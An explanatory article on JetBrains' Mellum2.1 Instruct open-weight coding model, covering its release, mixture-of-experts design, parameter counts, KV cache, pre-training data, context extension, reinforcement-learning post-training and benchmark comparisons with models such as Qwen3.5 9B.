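# Mellum2.1 Instruct: JetBrains' open model for simpler coding-agent tasks

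## What JetBrains released in November 2026

Mellum2.1 Instruct is a language model for programming, released in late November 2026 by JetBrains, which makes code editors such as IntelliJ IDEA and PyCharm. A language model is a program that continues the text it is given, including source code, so it can write and edit software. JetBrains intends this one for the easier steps of automated programming, such as small fixes, commands to run and questions about the code. Anyone can download it free from Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to *JetBrains releases Mellum2.1 Instruct* (2026), a news item on the software catalogue AlternativeTo.

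Apache 2.0 is a permissive licence, so a company may build the model into a product it sells, or train it further on its own code without releasing the result. If it distributes copies, it must include the licence and existing notices and mark the files it changed. JetBrains has used this licence for every open Mellum model since the first one in 2025.

JetBrains usually describes these releases as open source. Its own *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) uses the narrower term "open-weight" for the previous version, which fits better. Open-weight means that anyone can download the trained model and run it on their own machine, instead of sending requests to a company's servers. For Mellum2, JetBrains published the model files and a long account of how it made them, but it does not list the training data among the things it released.

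### Tokens, parameters and training

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Mellum2 has the same fixed vocabulary of 98,304 tokens as the first Mellum. According to The Technology Express, JetBrains has estimated that a million tokens is roughly 30,000 lines of code, which works out to about 33 tokens a line. To write an answer, the model calculates a probability for each token in the vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An answer of 400 tokens therefore takes roughly ten times as long to write as one of 40.

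Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside the model that determine those probabilities. Many small models use every parameter for every token. Mellum2.1 Instruct has 12 billion parameters but uses only about 2.5 billion for each token, because its layers contain many small sub-networks and each token passes through only a few of them. Engineers call this design a mixture of experts, and they call the parameters used for a given token the active parameters.

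Developers set a model's parameters in two stages. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text (about 10.6 trillion tokens for Mellum2), and the training program slightly adjusts the parameters each time to make the right token more likely. The pre-trained model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training adds that tendency by having the model imitate example conversations and then practise on tasks whose results a program can check. Kojic and colleagues describe both steps for Mellum2 in their May 2026 report. JetBrains made two finished models from the same pre-trained one, an Instruct version and a Thinking version.

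Mellum2.1 keeps that network. Almost all of the new work went into post-training, according to *Mellum2.1 Gets to Work* (2026), JetBrains' October announcement of the first 2.1 model.

### Why a version that does not reason aloud

An Instruct model answers directly, while a Thinking model first writes out its reasoning step by step. The reasoning consists of ordinary tokens, so generating it takes time and computing power even if no one reads it. *Mellum2 12B A2.5B Thinking*, a setup guide from the project behind vLLM, a widely used program for running models, recommends the June Thinking version for complex debugging and multi-step planning, and the Instruct version for quick answers.

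The delay from lengthy reasoning matters more in a coding agent than in a chat window. A coding agent is a language model that works on a codebase in a loop. Suppose a developer complains that an app prints dates in the wrong format. The agent searches the project for the code that prints dates, opens the file, changes a line, runs the tests and reads the output. If a test fails, it repeats the process. An ordinary program around the model carries out the searches and commands and returns the results to it as text. Every turn is a fresh request to the model, and a single job can take dozens of turns. Some turns are hard, such as working out why the format is wrong, but others only require knowing which command runs the tests, and a model that reasons at length before every turn slows down the easy ones too.

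An agent can also pass part of its job to a sub-agent, a model that gets one limited task and reports back. For example, a large, expensive model might have a small, fast one find every file that uses a certain function. In June, before the 2.1 models existed, JetBrains' *Mellum2 Goes Open Source* (2026) already listed gathering context, planning and validation among the steps that a small model could take over from a single large one.

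According to AlternativeTo, JetBrains released the model in November because it believes that simple requests make up much of a coding agent's work, and that explicit reasoning on them adds delay and uses more computation without improving the result. The company was also responding to people who run models on their own computers, who had repeatedly asked for a more concise model for moderately hard tasks. A laptop generates tokens far more slowly than a data-centre server, so users notice the wait when a page of reasoning comes before a one-line answer.

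The claim about quality holds better for some tasks than others. On agentic coding tests, the Instruct model performs nearly as well as the Thinking model while writing about half as many tokens. The small gap suggests that reasoning still helps a little on these tests, although fixing a real bug from start to finish is much harder than the requests JetBrains has in mind. For hard algorithmic and mathematical problems, JetBrains recommends the Thinking model. The case for leaving out the reasoning therefore applies to easy and moderately difficult work, and a developer who wants one model for everything would have to weigh the two.

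### What "fewer parameters" refers to

Mellum2.1 has 12 billion parameters and uses 2.5 billion per token, the same as Mellum2 in June. JetBrains stated in October that the architecture had not changed since version 2. The figures appear in the title of the older model's download page, *Mellum2 12B A2.5B Instruct*, where the A stands for active. In the short summary accompanying its news item, AlternativeTo writes that the new model doubled its predecessor's score and uses fewer parameters to generate tokens faster. Together, these claims give the false impression that JetBrains shrank the model.

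The phrase compares Mellum2.1 with Qwen3.5 9B, a rival open model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about 9 billion parameters, and is true only of active parameters. Mellum2.1 has more parameters in total, and a computer running it needs enough memory for all 12 billion. But it uses only about 2.5 billion parameters to process each token, compared with about 9 billion for Qwen3.5 9B, so it does less arithmetic per token. AlternativeTo attributes the model's higher speed to this difference.

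JetBrains doubled the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests, without changing the network's size or design, so the improvement came from the new training.

The number of parameters the Mellum family uses per token did fall once earlier, in June, with Mellum2. The original Mellum used all 4 billion of its parameters for every token, while Mellum2 uses 2.5 billion of its 12 billion, according to Neowin's *JetBrains open sources Mellum 2 featuring 12B total parameters*.

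### From Mellum to Mellum2.1

The family has grown in five steps:

- 2024: JetBrains puts the first Mellum, a 4-billion-parameter model for code completion, into its editors. The model is proprietary.
- 30 April 2025: JetBrains opens the weights of the base model on Hugging Face.
- 1 June 2026: JetBrains publishes Mellum2 in base, Instruct and Thinking versions, along with a launch article, JetBrains' *Introducing Mellum2* (2026).
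- 8 October 2026: Mellum2.1 Thinking follows. The company announces it simply as Mellum2.1.
- Late November 2026: Mellum2.1 Instruct completes the pair.

The first Mellum only completed code. As a programmer typed, it suggested the rest of the line or the next few lines at the cursor, and the programmer could accept the suggestion with a key press or type over it. JetBrains ran the model on its own servers. It had trained the model from scratch on more than four trillion tokens, according to The Stack's *JetBrains open sources coding model trained from scratch*, and the model could complete code in 14 languages, including C, Java, Rust and TypeScript.

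Its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, was 8,192 tokens, or about 250 lines of code by JetBrains' own ratio. That is enough to finish a function but far too little for an agent that has to keep track of several files and the output of its own commands. Mellum2 can take in 131,072 tokens, or close to 4,000 lines.

The version JetBrains opened in 2025 also needed fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired task, before developers could use it. JetBrains supplied some versions it had already fine-tuned for Python, but only for testing and experimentation, The Technology Express noted.

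JetBrains' *Mellum Goes Open Source* (2025) calls a model this narrow a "focal model", meaning one that does a single thing well and doesn't attempt breadth. Elsewhere JetBrains explained that "not every model needs to be a generalist." This makes sense for code completion. A suggestion is useless if it arrives after the programmer has typed the line, so the model has to be small, and a small model has little capacity to spare for subjects like history or poetry. The company planned a whole family of these models, one per task, and named diff prediction, which means predicting a change to existing code, as another possible task.

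Kojic and colleagues present Mellum2 as the "general-purpose successor" to the completion model, able to write and edit code, find bugs, call other programs, work through a project as an agent and hold long conversations about code. They explain that developers who once wanted a line finished now expect a model to write whole functions, debug and navigate a project. A competitive coding model has to do all of this while staying cheap enough to run at scale. Using a separate model for each task does not work very well, since an agent switches between tasks from one turn to the next.

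Mellum2 is still narrow in some of the ways the first model was. It handles only text, and its training concentrated on natural language and code. Like the first model, it was also trained to fill gaps in text. During pre-training, the engineers cut a passage out of many documents and had the model fill the gap using the text on both sides. An editor needs this ability when the cursor is in the middle of a file.

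JetBrains still used the term "focal models" in its June announcement, but it now meant fast components that handle frequent tasks inside a larger system, alongside the most capable models available. In 2025, the term had meant a model with one job. In the 2026 sense, a focal model can sort incoming requests, summarise documents and serve as a sub-agent, as long as it is quick and another model does the hardest part. This stretches the word a good deal, but it describes Mellum2.1 Instruct accurately, because JetBrains now limits what it offers the model for by the difficulty of a request rather than by its kind, as it once did.

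JetBrains acknowledged in October that Mellum2, though fast, could not at first work inside a repository (the store of files that makes up a software project) as well as the company wanted. JetBrains spent the summer of 2026 training the model to do so.

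## The network: 12 billion parameters, 2.5 billion used per token

Mellum2.1 uses the network JetBrains designed for Mellum2. Kojic and colleagues published its dimensions in May 2026, in enough detail to check both parameter counts with simple arithmetic.

Mellum2 is a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which changes the numbers a little. After the last layer, the network converts the list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Mellum2 has 28 layers and a width of 2,304, meaning that each list contains 2,304 numbers.

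Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each token separately. In a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, the feed-forward part is a single block. In Mellum2, it consists of 64 experts, only eight of which run for each token.

### One token's path through a layer

Suppose the model is processing the variable name `date` in a line that prints a date. The token's own list of numbers contains little about this variable. The useful information is on the earlier line where the program read the date from a file.

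Attention retrieves information from earlier tokens. The layer multiplies each token's list of numbers by trained matrices to get shorter lists of 128 numbers, called queries, keys and values. A query represents the information needed to process the current token, a key represents the information available from an earlier token, and a value contains that information. The layer compares a query with each earlier key by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. It converts these scores into weights that sum to 1, with the largest weights for the closest matches, and uses them to average the values.

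Mellum2 computes 32 queries per token in every layer, and each can retrieve different information, such as the variable's type or the function that contains the line. The layer combines the 32 results into 2,304 numbers and adds each to the corresponding number in the token's list.

Next comes the router, a small matrix that gives each of the 64 experts a score for this token. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Inference Optimization Techniques for Mixture of Experts Models*, set out the standard procedure from there. The layer converts the scores into probabilities, keeps the experts with the highest ones (eight in Mellum2), runs them on the token and takes a weighted average of their outputs:

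y = Σ (θᵢ / S) × Eᵢ(x)

Here x is the token's list of numbers, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, θᵢ is that expert's probability, and S is the total of the chosen experts' probabilities. The sum covers only the chosen experts, and dividing by S makes their weights add up to 1. If a layer ran just two experts, with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10, their outputs would count for 75% and 25% of the result.

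An expert is a small feed-forward network made of three matrices. Two of them each turn the token's 2,304 numbers into a list of 896. The expert applies a fixed nonlinear function to each number in one list, multiplies the result by the other list, number by number, and uses the third matrix to turn the product back into 2,304 numbers.

For each token in each layer, the router chooses a new group of eight experts from 64, which allows about 4.4 billion different groups. The experts develop any specialities during training; engineers don't assign them to topics such as Python or date handling. These specialities may not match any category a programmer would recognise.

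Mellum2 runs exactly eight experts per layer for every token, whether it is a closing bracket or part of a difficult line of code. It therefore lacks an advantage that Liu and colleagues attribute to the mixture-of-experts approach in general, the ability to use more experts for harder inputs than for simple ones.

### Training the router

The router's parameters start out random, like those of the experts, and training adjusts both together. An expert that happens to be slightly better early on can receive more tokens and therefore more training, which improves it further and leads the router to send it still more tokens. The other experts then learn little but still take up memory.

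JetBrains discouraged this with a load-balancing penalty, a term in the training objective that grows when the router distributes tokens unevenly. A penalty weight of 0.01 gave better results in short trial runs, but Kojic and colleagues used 0.001 for the full run to avoid forcing an artificially even split among the experts. They also measured balance across a whole batch of training texts. Balancing within each text gave a slightly lower error in short runs, but it is more restrictive, since the router then has to spread the tokens of a single Python file over all the experts.

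Some developers also cap the number of tokens an expert can accept, and tokens over the cap skip that expert. JetBrains used no cap, so every token reached all eight of its experts. Early in training, while the load was still uneven, each step took about 15% longer than with a cap of 1.5 times an even share of the tokens. The gap shrank as the load evened out.

JetBrains also considered a newer method, popularised by the Chinese company DeepSeek, that balances the load by adjusting the router's scores directly and needs no penalty. In short trials, it worked as well as the penalty or slightly better. JetBrains kept the penalty because Alibaba's Qwen3 models use it, and every major open-source program for running language models already supported the Qwen3 layout. Developers could therefore run Mellum2 with very little new code. JetBrains plans to switch methods in its next design.

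### Counting the parameters

Each expert has three 2,304-by-896 matrices, with about 6.19 million parameters in total. The remaining parameter counts can be calculated from the model's other dimensions, which also appear on the download page for the base model, JetBrains' *Mellum2 Base*.

| Part | Calculation | All parameters | Used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 28 layers × 64 experts × 6.19 million | 11.10 billion | 1.39 billion |
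| Attention | 28 layers × 21.2 million | 0.59 billion | 0.59 billion |
| Token tables | 2 × 98,304 × 2,304 | 0.45 billion | 0.45 billion |
| Routers | 28 layers × 2,304 × 64 | 0.004 billion | 0.004 billion |
| Total | | 12.15 billion | 2.44 billion |

Each layer's 21.2 million attention parameters are in four matrices. One produces the 32 queries, and another converts the 32 results back to the network's width. These two have 2,304 × 4,096 parameters each. The key and value matrices are each an eighth of that size, because Mellum2 computes only four keys and four values per token.

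Mellum2 has two token tables, one at the start of the network that turns tokens into lists of numbers and one at the end that turns lists of numbers back into tokens. Some small models save memory by using a single table for both.

JetBrains gives the totals as about 12 billion parameters overall and 2.5 billion used per token. The second figure includes the first token table, where the model only looks up one row of 2,304 numbers for each token. Without that table, about 2.2 billion parameters take part in the calculation for each token.

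The experts hold 91% of the parameters but only 57% of the active ones. Eight experts with a width of 896 do about as much arithmetic as one ordinary feed-forward block with a width of 7,168, so Mellum2 takes about as much computation as a dense model of 2.4 billion parameters. The other 56 experts in each layer add 9.7 billion parameters in which the network can store knowledge of programming languages and libraries. They add almost nothing to the arithmetic, but they have to stay in memory because the network may use any of them for the next token.

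### Attention and the KV cache

A model that writes one token at a time needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every step. Recomputing them would be wasteful, so the program running the model stores them in the KV cache. The cache grows with the length of the text, and the processor has to read it for every new token. A server handling 50 requests at once needs a separate cache for each.

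Mellum2 keeps the cache small partly through grouped-query attention. In the original transformer design, each query has its own key and value, which would mean 32 keys and 32 values per token in every layer. Mellum2 computes only four of each and shares each key-value pair among eight queries, so the cache is an eighth of the size it would be under the original design.

The other method is sliding-window attention. In 21 of the 28 layers, attention covers only the most recent 1,024 tokens, or about 31 lines of code by JetBrains' ratio. The other seven layers cover the entire text. Information about a function defined 2,000 lines earlier has to come in through one of those seven, and the layers above it can then use that information too. Most of what a programmer needs to know about a line is close to it, so short windows reduce quality less than one might expect.

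For each token, a layer stores four keys and four values of 128 numbers each, or 1,024 numbers in all. Each number is 16 bits, or two bytes, so a layer uses 2,048 bytes per token. At the maximum text length of 131,072 tokens, a full-attention layer needs about 268 megabytes, and all seven need 1.88 gigabytes. The 21 windowed layers together add only 44 megabytes, as long as the program discards entries that have left the window.

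The cache takes up about 1.9 gigabytes in total. It would take up 7.5 gigabytes if all 28 layers covered the whole text, and 60 gigabytes if there were also 32 keys and values per token.

### Designs that JetBrains rejected

JetBrains meant to use Mellum2 in its own editors, so it started with a speed requirement. The model had to run as fast on a single Nvidia H100 data-centre chip as Qwen2.5-7B, a dense Alibaba model with about 7 billion parameters. Within that limit, the engineers looked for the design with the best benchmark scores.

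JetBrains first tried dense networks with 24 to 40 layers and widths from 2,304 to 4,096. Deep networks were slow because layers run one after another. Wide, shallow networks ran faster, but none of the dense designs consistently scored higher than Qwen2.5-7B. JetBrains also tested DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which compresses keys and values before storing them. This made it possible to fit about 5.5 billion parameters into the same time, but the gain in quality did not justify the more complicated training. vLLM, the software used to run the models, supported only one compression setting at the time, which was too coarse to save much memory in such a small model.

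A mixture of experts did better. JetBrains began with the design of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model with 30.5 billion parameters, 3.3 billion of them active. It has 48 layers and uses eight of its 128 experts for each token, according to Hugging Face's *Qwen3MoE*. JetBrains shrank the design while keeping its proportions, and halved the experts to 64 because more would not fit in the chip's memory.

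Choosing how many experts to run at once was harder. Running two instead of eight cut the delay by a factor of about 1.5, but answer quality fell substantially. Earlier research had also found that using a very small share of the experts can hurt small models. Kojic and colleagues found that a model with eight active experts could have up to about 15 billion parameters and still match the speed of Qwen2.5-7B. Mellum2 is well below that limit, at 12 billion.

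Some models include a shared expert that runs for every token alongside the chosen ones, but at this size it slowed the model down without measurably improving it. Replacing some of the expert layers with dense ones, another common design, also slowed the model without improving it.

The number of keys and values per token hardly affects speed when a server handles one request at a time, because the cache is then small. Under heavy load, it matters more than anything else the engineers tested. The first Mellum, which has eight, had only about the same throughput as Qwen2.5-7B, which has four and is nearly twice as large. JetBrains chose four for Mellum2 because eight made it too slow under load and two made its answers too poor. A sliding window of 1,024 tokens gave better results than one of 512.

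JetBrains' most debatable decision was not to use a hybrid network. Hybrids replace most of the attention layers with recurrent ones, which summarise the preceding text in a fixed-size block of numbers, so they can handle very long inputs efficiently. JetBrains built several versions based on Qwen3-Next, an Alibaba design that keeps full attention in every fourth layer, but all of them were considerably slower than ordinary attention on short inputs. Updating the block takes more arithmetic than attending to a short text, and the available software was less well optimised for it.

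This was a good reason to reject hybrids for code completion. JetBrains tested its candidates on requests typical of completion in its editors, with about 2,300 tokens of input and 256 of output, usually one request at a time. A coding agent's requests can be far longer, and Kojic and colleagues acknowledge that hybrids are very attractive for long texts and many simultaneous requests. Qwen3.5, the family that includes Mellum2.1's closest rival, adopted the hybrid design. Mellum2.1 therefore does agent work on a network that JetBrains optimised mainly for code completion, although the windowed layers provide part of the savings a hybrid would.

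### Predicting one token further ahead

During training, Mellum2 had an extra layer on top of the 28 it normally uses. This layer, called a multi-token prediction (MTP) head, uses the network's internal values to predict the token after the next one. If the text so far is `for i in`, the main network has to predict `range`, and the MTP head has to predict the opening bracket that follows it. JetBrains added only a tenth of the head's error to the training objective, so predicting the next token still mattered far more.

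The usual explanation for why this helps is that the main network gets credit for representing where the text is going, beyond the very next token. To test the effect, JetBrains trained a mixture-of-experts model with 14 billion parameters on 105 billion tokens, once with the head and once without. The head made training 7% slower. Both versions were almost equally good at predicting the next token, but their benchmark scores differed:

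| Benchmark | What it tests | Without MTP | With MTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Short Python functions | 20.7% | 31.1% |
| MBPP | Short Python functions | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 37.5% | 41.1% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 30.6% | 33.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 41.3% | 40.1% |
| Winogrande | Resolving ambiguous pronouns | 59.5% | 58.0% |

The ten-point gain on HumanEval amounts to only 17 more correct answers, because the benchmark has 164 problems. The score on MBPP, which tests much the same skill, did not change. The score on a stricter version of HumanEval rose by eight points, but that version uses the same problems with more tests, so it is weak as separate evidence. The smaller gains in general knowledge and mathematics are more convincing because they appear on different kinds of questions. The head probably helped, and it added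 only 7% to training time, but this experiment is not enough to establish a ten-point gain in coding.

The head can also speed up a finished model by proposing tokens for the main network to check. JetBrains left the head out of the files it published in June 2026. When a Hugging Face user asked about the missing parameters, JetBrains said the head was mainly meant to improve pre-training and might be included in the next minor release. Both Mellum2.1 models include it, according to AlternativeTo.

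### Pre-training on 10.65 trillion tokens

JetBrains trained Mellum2 from scratch, starting mostly with general web text and moving gradually towards code and mathematics.

| Phase | Tokens | Web and general knowledge | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.18 trillion | 70% | 23% | 6% |
| 2 | 2.79 trillion | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| 3 | 1.69 trillion | 23% | 59% | 18% |

Code made up about a third of the tokens across the whole run. The order of the data matters because the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters, varied during training. JetBrains held it constant through most of the first two phases, then lowered it steadily to zero in the third. Kojic and colleagues consider a model most sensitive to data quality during that decline, so they saved the best data for the third phase.

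Good code is scarce, so JetBrains trained the model on its collection of public source files three times, for a total of about 958 billion tokens. It repeated no dataset more than four times because it found that further repetition stopped helping. It also added synthetic material, such as code reviews, explanations and translations between programming languages.

The model had to fill a gap in half of the texts in the first phase and a tenth in the second, because JetBrains wanted it to read the newly added high-quality texts mostly in their normal order. In the third phase the share returned to half, but only for source code.

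Training began on 256 Nvidia H200 chips and moved to 128 about midway. It took 323,459 steps, each with about 33.6 million tokens at full batch size. In trial runs, a recent optimiser called Muon, which calculates how to change the parameters, gave an error roughly 2.5% lower than the more common AdamW.

The pre-trained Mellum2 scored higher than Qwen2.5-7B on seven of the 18 benchmarks that Kojic and colleagues report, and lower on the other 11. It led by 59.3% to 48.6% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but trailed by 41.5% to 55.5% on HumanEval and by 10.0% to 24.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems. It therefore did not meet the standard JetBrains had used to reject dense designs, which was to beat Qwen2.5-7B consistently.

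The comparison doesn't show the effect of architecture alone, because Alibaba and JetBrains trained on different data. Mellum2 got these scores with about a third as many active parameters, and on several benchmarks it trailed by less than two points. Its HumanEval score rose substantially in post-training.

### Extending the context to 131,072 tokens

Pre-training used texts of at most 8,192 tokens. A separate training stage extended that limit to 131,072.

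Long inputs are difficult because of how the network represents word order. Before attention compares queries and keys, it rotates them by angles that depend on each token's position, so that the comparison reflects how far apart two tokens are. At distances much greater than 8,192 tokens, some of these rotations reach angles that never occurred in training, and attention becomes unreliable. A method called YaRN solves this by slowing some of the rotations, so that long distances produce angles closer to those seen in training.

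JetBrains applied YaRN only to the seven layers that cover the whole text. The other 21 never compare tokens more than 1,024 positions apart, so they didn't need it. The engineers tested this with RULER, a benchmark of how well a model finds and uses information in long texts. On texts of about 64,000 tokens, the model scored 0.64 with YaRN in only those seven layers, 0.52 when a simpler method changed the rotations in every layer, and 0.33 with the rotations unchanged.

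Most of the training texts came from a rebalanced version of the phase 3 mixture. JetBrains added records of coding agents at work, which are naturally long, and gap-filling exercises that placed related files from the same project before the file with the gap. These exercises trained the model to use information from one file while completing another, as it must in a real repository. Adding a published mixture of long texts from OLMo 3, an open model, lowered the RULER scores by two to three points.

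Benchmark scores had almost stopped improving after about 30 billion tokens, but JetBrains continued to 117 billion, about 1% of the amount used in pre-training. The router needed the extra training because its load balance had shifted with the longer texts and was still improving well after the scores had levelled off.

RULER probably understates what the model could do at this stage. The model scored close to zero on the benchmark's question-answering tasks because, without post-training, it responded to a question by writing more questions in the same style. JetBrains decided against adding similar questions to the training mixture because that would have prepared the model for the benchmark without making it better at reading long texts.

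## The predecessor: Mellum2 Instruct of June 2026

JetBrains post-trained the Instruct and Thinking versions of Mellum2 separately. Each version went through two steps: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example conversations, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on tasks that a program can score.

### Imitating example conversations

The examples covered ordinary chat, coding requests in several languages, tool use and refusals of harmful requests. They also included trajectories, which are full records of coding agents working in repositories. Some of the tool-use examples contained errors so the model would learn to recover from them.

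In this stage the model still predicts the next token, but the training program counts only its errors in the assistant's replies, so the model learns to write answers and no longer learns to write the user's questions. Many of the examples contained written-out reasoning before the reply, which JetBrains deleted for the Instruct model and kept for the Thinking model.

JetBrains trained the Instruct model on its examples three times, for a total of about 47 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the amount used in pre-training. The learning rate peaked at a tenth of its earlier maximum. Training the Thinking model took about 167 billion tokens, partly because reasoning text is long and partly because JetBrains turned each long conversation into as many as five training examples.

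Kojic and colleagues report that in early runs the model introduced itself as an assistant developed by Google, although JetBrains had used no Google model to generate the training data. They added a small set of conversations in which the assistant gives its name as Mellum 2, and included each one three times.

JetBrains also published the Instruct model as it stood after this stage, for researchers who want to study it or continue the training differently. That version's scores let readers separate the effects of the two stages.

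### Practising on tasks that a program can score

In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. JetBrains assembled 260,500 tasks, mostly from public collections.

| Domain | Prompts | Typical task | How the program scores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60,000 | Solve a problem, sometimes with a calculator or Python | Compares the final answer with the correct one |
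| Code | 57,500 | Solve a competition problem, or write and debug code | Runs tests |
| Following instructions | 49,500 | Answer in a required format | Checks the answer against fixed rules |
| Tool use | 36,000 | Choose a function to call, or manage a calendar and email | For office tasks, compares the end state with the correct one |
| Reasoning | 35,000 | Solve logic puzzles and play simple games | Uses a separate checker for each of about 100 kinds of puzzle |
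| Knowledge | 22,500 | Answer multiple-choice questions | Compares the choice with the correct one |

JetBrains wrote some of the coding tasks itself. These cover twelve languages and include debugging from an error report, writing tests and making code more secure. The score is the share of tests that the code passes. Multiple-choice questions make up only 9% of the prompts because JetBrains found that too many of them made the model worse at following instructions.

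Many developers of chat models train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its predictions as scores. Kojic and colleagues avoided this because errors in the predictions can mislead the training. They write that a program can unambiguously check the answers to every one of their prompts, which is slightly too strong because their checkers also include a language model that grades free-form answers.

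The checkers ran on separate machines from the rest of the training. If one broke down, the program repeated the check. Otherwise a correct answer would have scored zero because of a server fault, and training would have made that answer less likely.

Each training step used 256 prompts with 16 responses each, which makes 4,096 responses per step and about two million over 500 steps. An attempt was limited to ten turns and 16,384 tokens, or about 500 lines of code by JetBrains' ratio.

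### How the learning rule works

JetBrains used a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each response with the other responses to the same prompt. The result of the comparison is called the advantage:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (1 / (G − 1)) × Σ Rⱼ

Here Rᵢ is the score of response i, and G is the number of responses to the prompt, 16 in this case. The second term is the average score of the other 15 responses.

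Suppose the model makes 16 attempts to fix a bug. Four pass the tests and score 1, and the other 12 fail and score 0. Each attempt's advantage is its score minus the average score of the other 15. For a passing attempt, that average is 3/15 = 0.2, so its advantage is 1 − 0.2 = +0.8. For a failing attempt, the average is 4/15 ≈ 0.27, so its advantage is 0 − 0.27 = −0.27. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the passing attempts and lowers the probability of those in the failing ones, in proportion to their advantages.

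The comparison adjusts for the task's difficulty. If 15 of 16 attempts pass, each pass has an advantage of only +0.07, while the failure has −1. If only one attempt passes, it has an advantage of +1 and each failure has −0.07.

If all 16 attempts pass, each scores 1 and the average of the others is also 1, so every advantage is zero. The same is true if all 16 fail. The model learns nothing from such a group, whether the task was too easy or too hard. JetBrains therefore ran about 1.5 times as many prompts as it needed at each step and discarded the groups with identical scores. That comes to roughly 192,000 prompts over the run, which is less than one full pass through the collection.

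Every token in a response has the same advantage, so the line that fixed the bug gets the same credit as a pointless comment next to it. Over many attempts, however, the useful line appears mostly in responses that pass, while the comment appears in both passing and failing responses, so its effects largely cancel out.

The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a measure of how much they vary. The division magnifies the advantages in groups where almost every attempt got the same result. A single passing attempt among 16 would have an advantage of nearly 4, compared with 1 under JetBrains' rule. Without the division, one lucky success on a very hard task has less influence on the model.

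Two limits keep a single step from changing the model too much. The rule stops raising a token's probability once it reaches 1.28 times its value at the start of the step, and stops lowering it at 0.8 times that value. The upper limit is looser, so the model can adopt successful behaviour a little faster than it abandons unsuccessful behaviour.

Many versions of the method also penalize moving away from the fine-tuned model. JetBrains left out this penalty, as several other recent projects have done. The learning rule therefore protected what the model had learned from the example conversations only if it also helped on the practice tasks.

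### Why a mixture of experts needs an extra filter

One copy of the model generated the responses, and a second copy, using different chips and software, learned from them. This saves time because the second copy can train on finished responses while the first generates new ones. A response could be up to two training steps old when the second copy trained on it.

Even with identical parameters, the two copies give a token slightly different probabilities because they round numbers differently. In a dense network, the rounding usually changes the result very little, but in a mixture of experts it can change which experts process the token. If the router's eighth and ninth choices are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can swap them. With a new choice in each of the 28 layers, a 1,000-token response has 28,000 opportunities for such a swap.

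To correct for the mismatch, the learning rule multiplies each token's contribution by the training copy's probability divided by the generating copy's. If the generating copy gave a token a probability of 10% and the training copy gives it 60%, that token would count six times as much as one on which the copies match. A rounding error could therefore let a few such tokens dominate a whole step.

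JetBrains used a filter called IcePop, which ignores any token whose ratio is below 0.5 or above 5. Reducing a ratio of 6 to 5 instead would still let the token have a large effect on the model. Kojic and colleagues considered it safer to drop such tokens, since a very large ratio probably means that the router chose a different expert.

### The Instruct model starts to reason aloud

During an early reinforcement learning run, the Instruct model began to reason in its answers, without the markers that separate the Thinking model's reasoning from the rest of its output. One maths answer contained the sentence "Wait, perhaps I missed a case."

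This happened because the score depended on whether the answer was correct, and a model that writes out its working can do more computation before answering. JetBrains had removed reasoning from the fine-tuning examples, but the model had already learned to produce it from long reasoning texts in the pre-training data. Reinforcement learning only had to make it more likely.

JetBrains responded by penalizing words that often accompany this kind of reasoning, such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm". The penalty reduced a correct answer's score in three tiers, depending on how many of these words it contained. Among correct answers to the same prompt, those with fewer such words therefore had a higher advantage. The penalty did not apply to tasks where the words might belong in the answer.

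Near the end of training, the average maths answer contained 0.6 of these words, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. The rate per 1,000 characters fell less sharply, from 0.75 to 0.21. These figures imply that the average answer shrank from roughly 9,700 characters to 2,900, so the model did not get around the penalty simply by avoiding the listed words.

Shortening the answers may have reduced accuracy. Kojic and colleagues do not report benchmark scores for the run without the penalty, so the size of any loss is unknown.

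### Scores in June 2026

JetBrains compared Mellum2 Instruct with five other open-weight models, all answering without a separate reasoning phase. The other five were Alibaba's Qwen3.5 in two sizes (4B and 9B), the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3 7B, Mistral's Ministral 3 14B and ByteDance's Seed-Coder 8B. The table gives percentages for some of the tests, taken from the results JetBrains lists on the model's download page.

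| Benchmark | What it asks the model to do | Mellum2 after SFT | Mellum2 after RLVR | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvalPlus | Write short Python functions that pass many extra tests | 76.2 | 78.4 | 71.8 |
| MultiPL-E | Write short functions in seven other languages | 64.6 | 67.1 | 67.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Solve programming-competition problems | 30.9 | 37.2 | 63.7 |
| BFCL v3 | Call the right functions over a conversation of several turns | 43.1 | 66.3 | 70.5 |
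| AIME | Solve problems from an American school mathematics competition | 29.9 | 41.7 | 58.3 |
| IFEval | Follow instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit | 69.3 | 75.8 | 83.9 |
| MMLU-Redux | Answer exam questions in many subjects | 77.4 | 78.1 | 91.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 38.9 | 40.9 | 79.8 |

Mellum2 Instruct had the highest EvalPlus score of the six models. Ministral 3 14B, which uses more than five times as many parameters per token, came second with 74.1%. Kojic and colleagues attribute the result to the large share of code in the pre-training data, but their measurements suggest fine-tuning mattered more. Before post-training, Mellum2 and Qwen3.5 4B both averaged about 49% on the two tests that make up EvalPlus. Fine-tuning alone raised Mellum2 to 76.2%, while the finished Qwen3.5 4B reached 69.4%.

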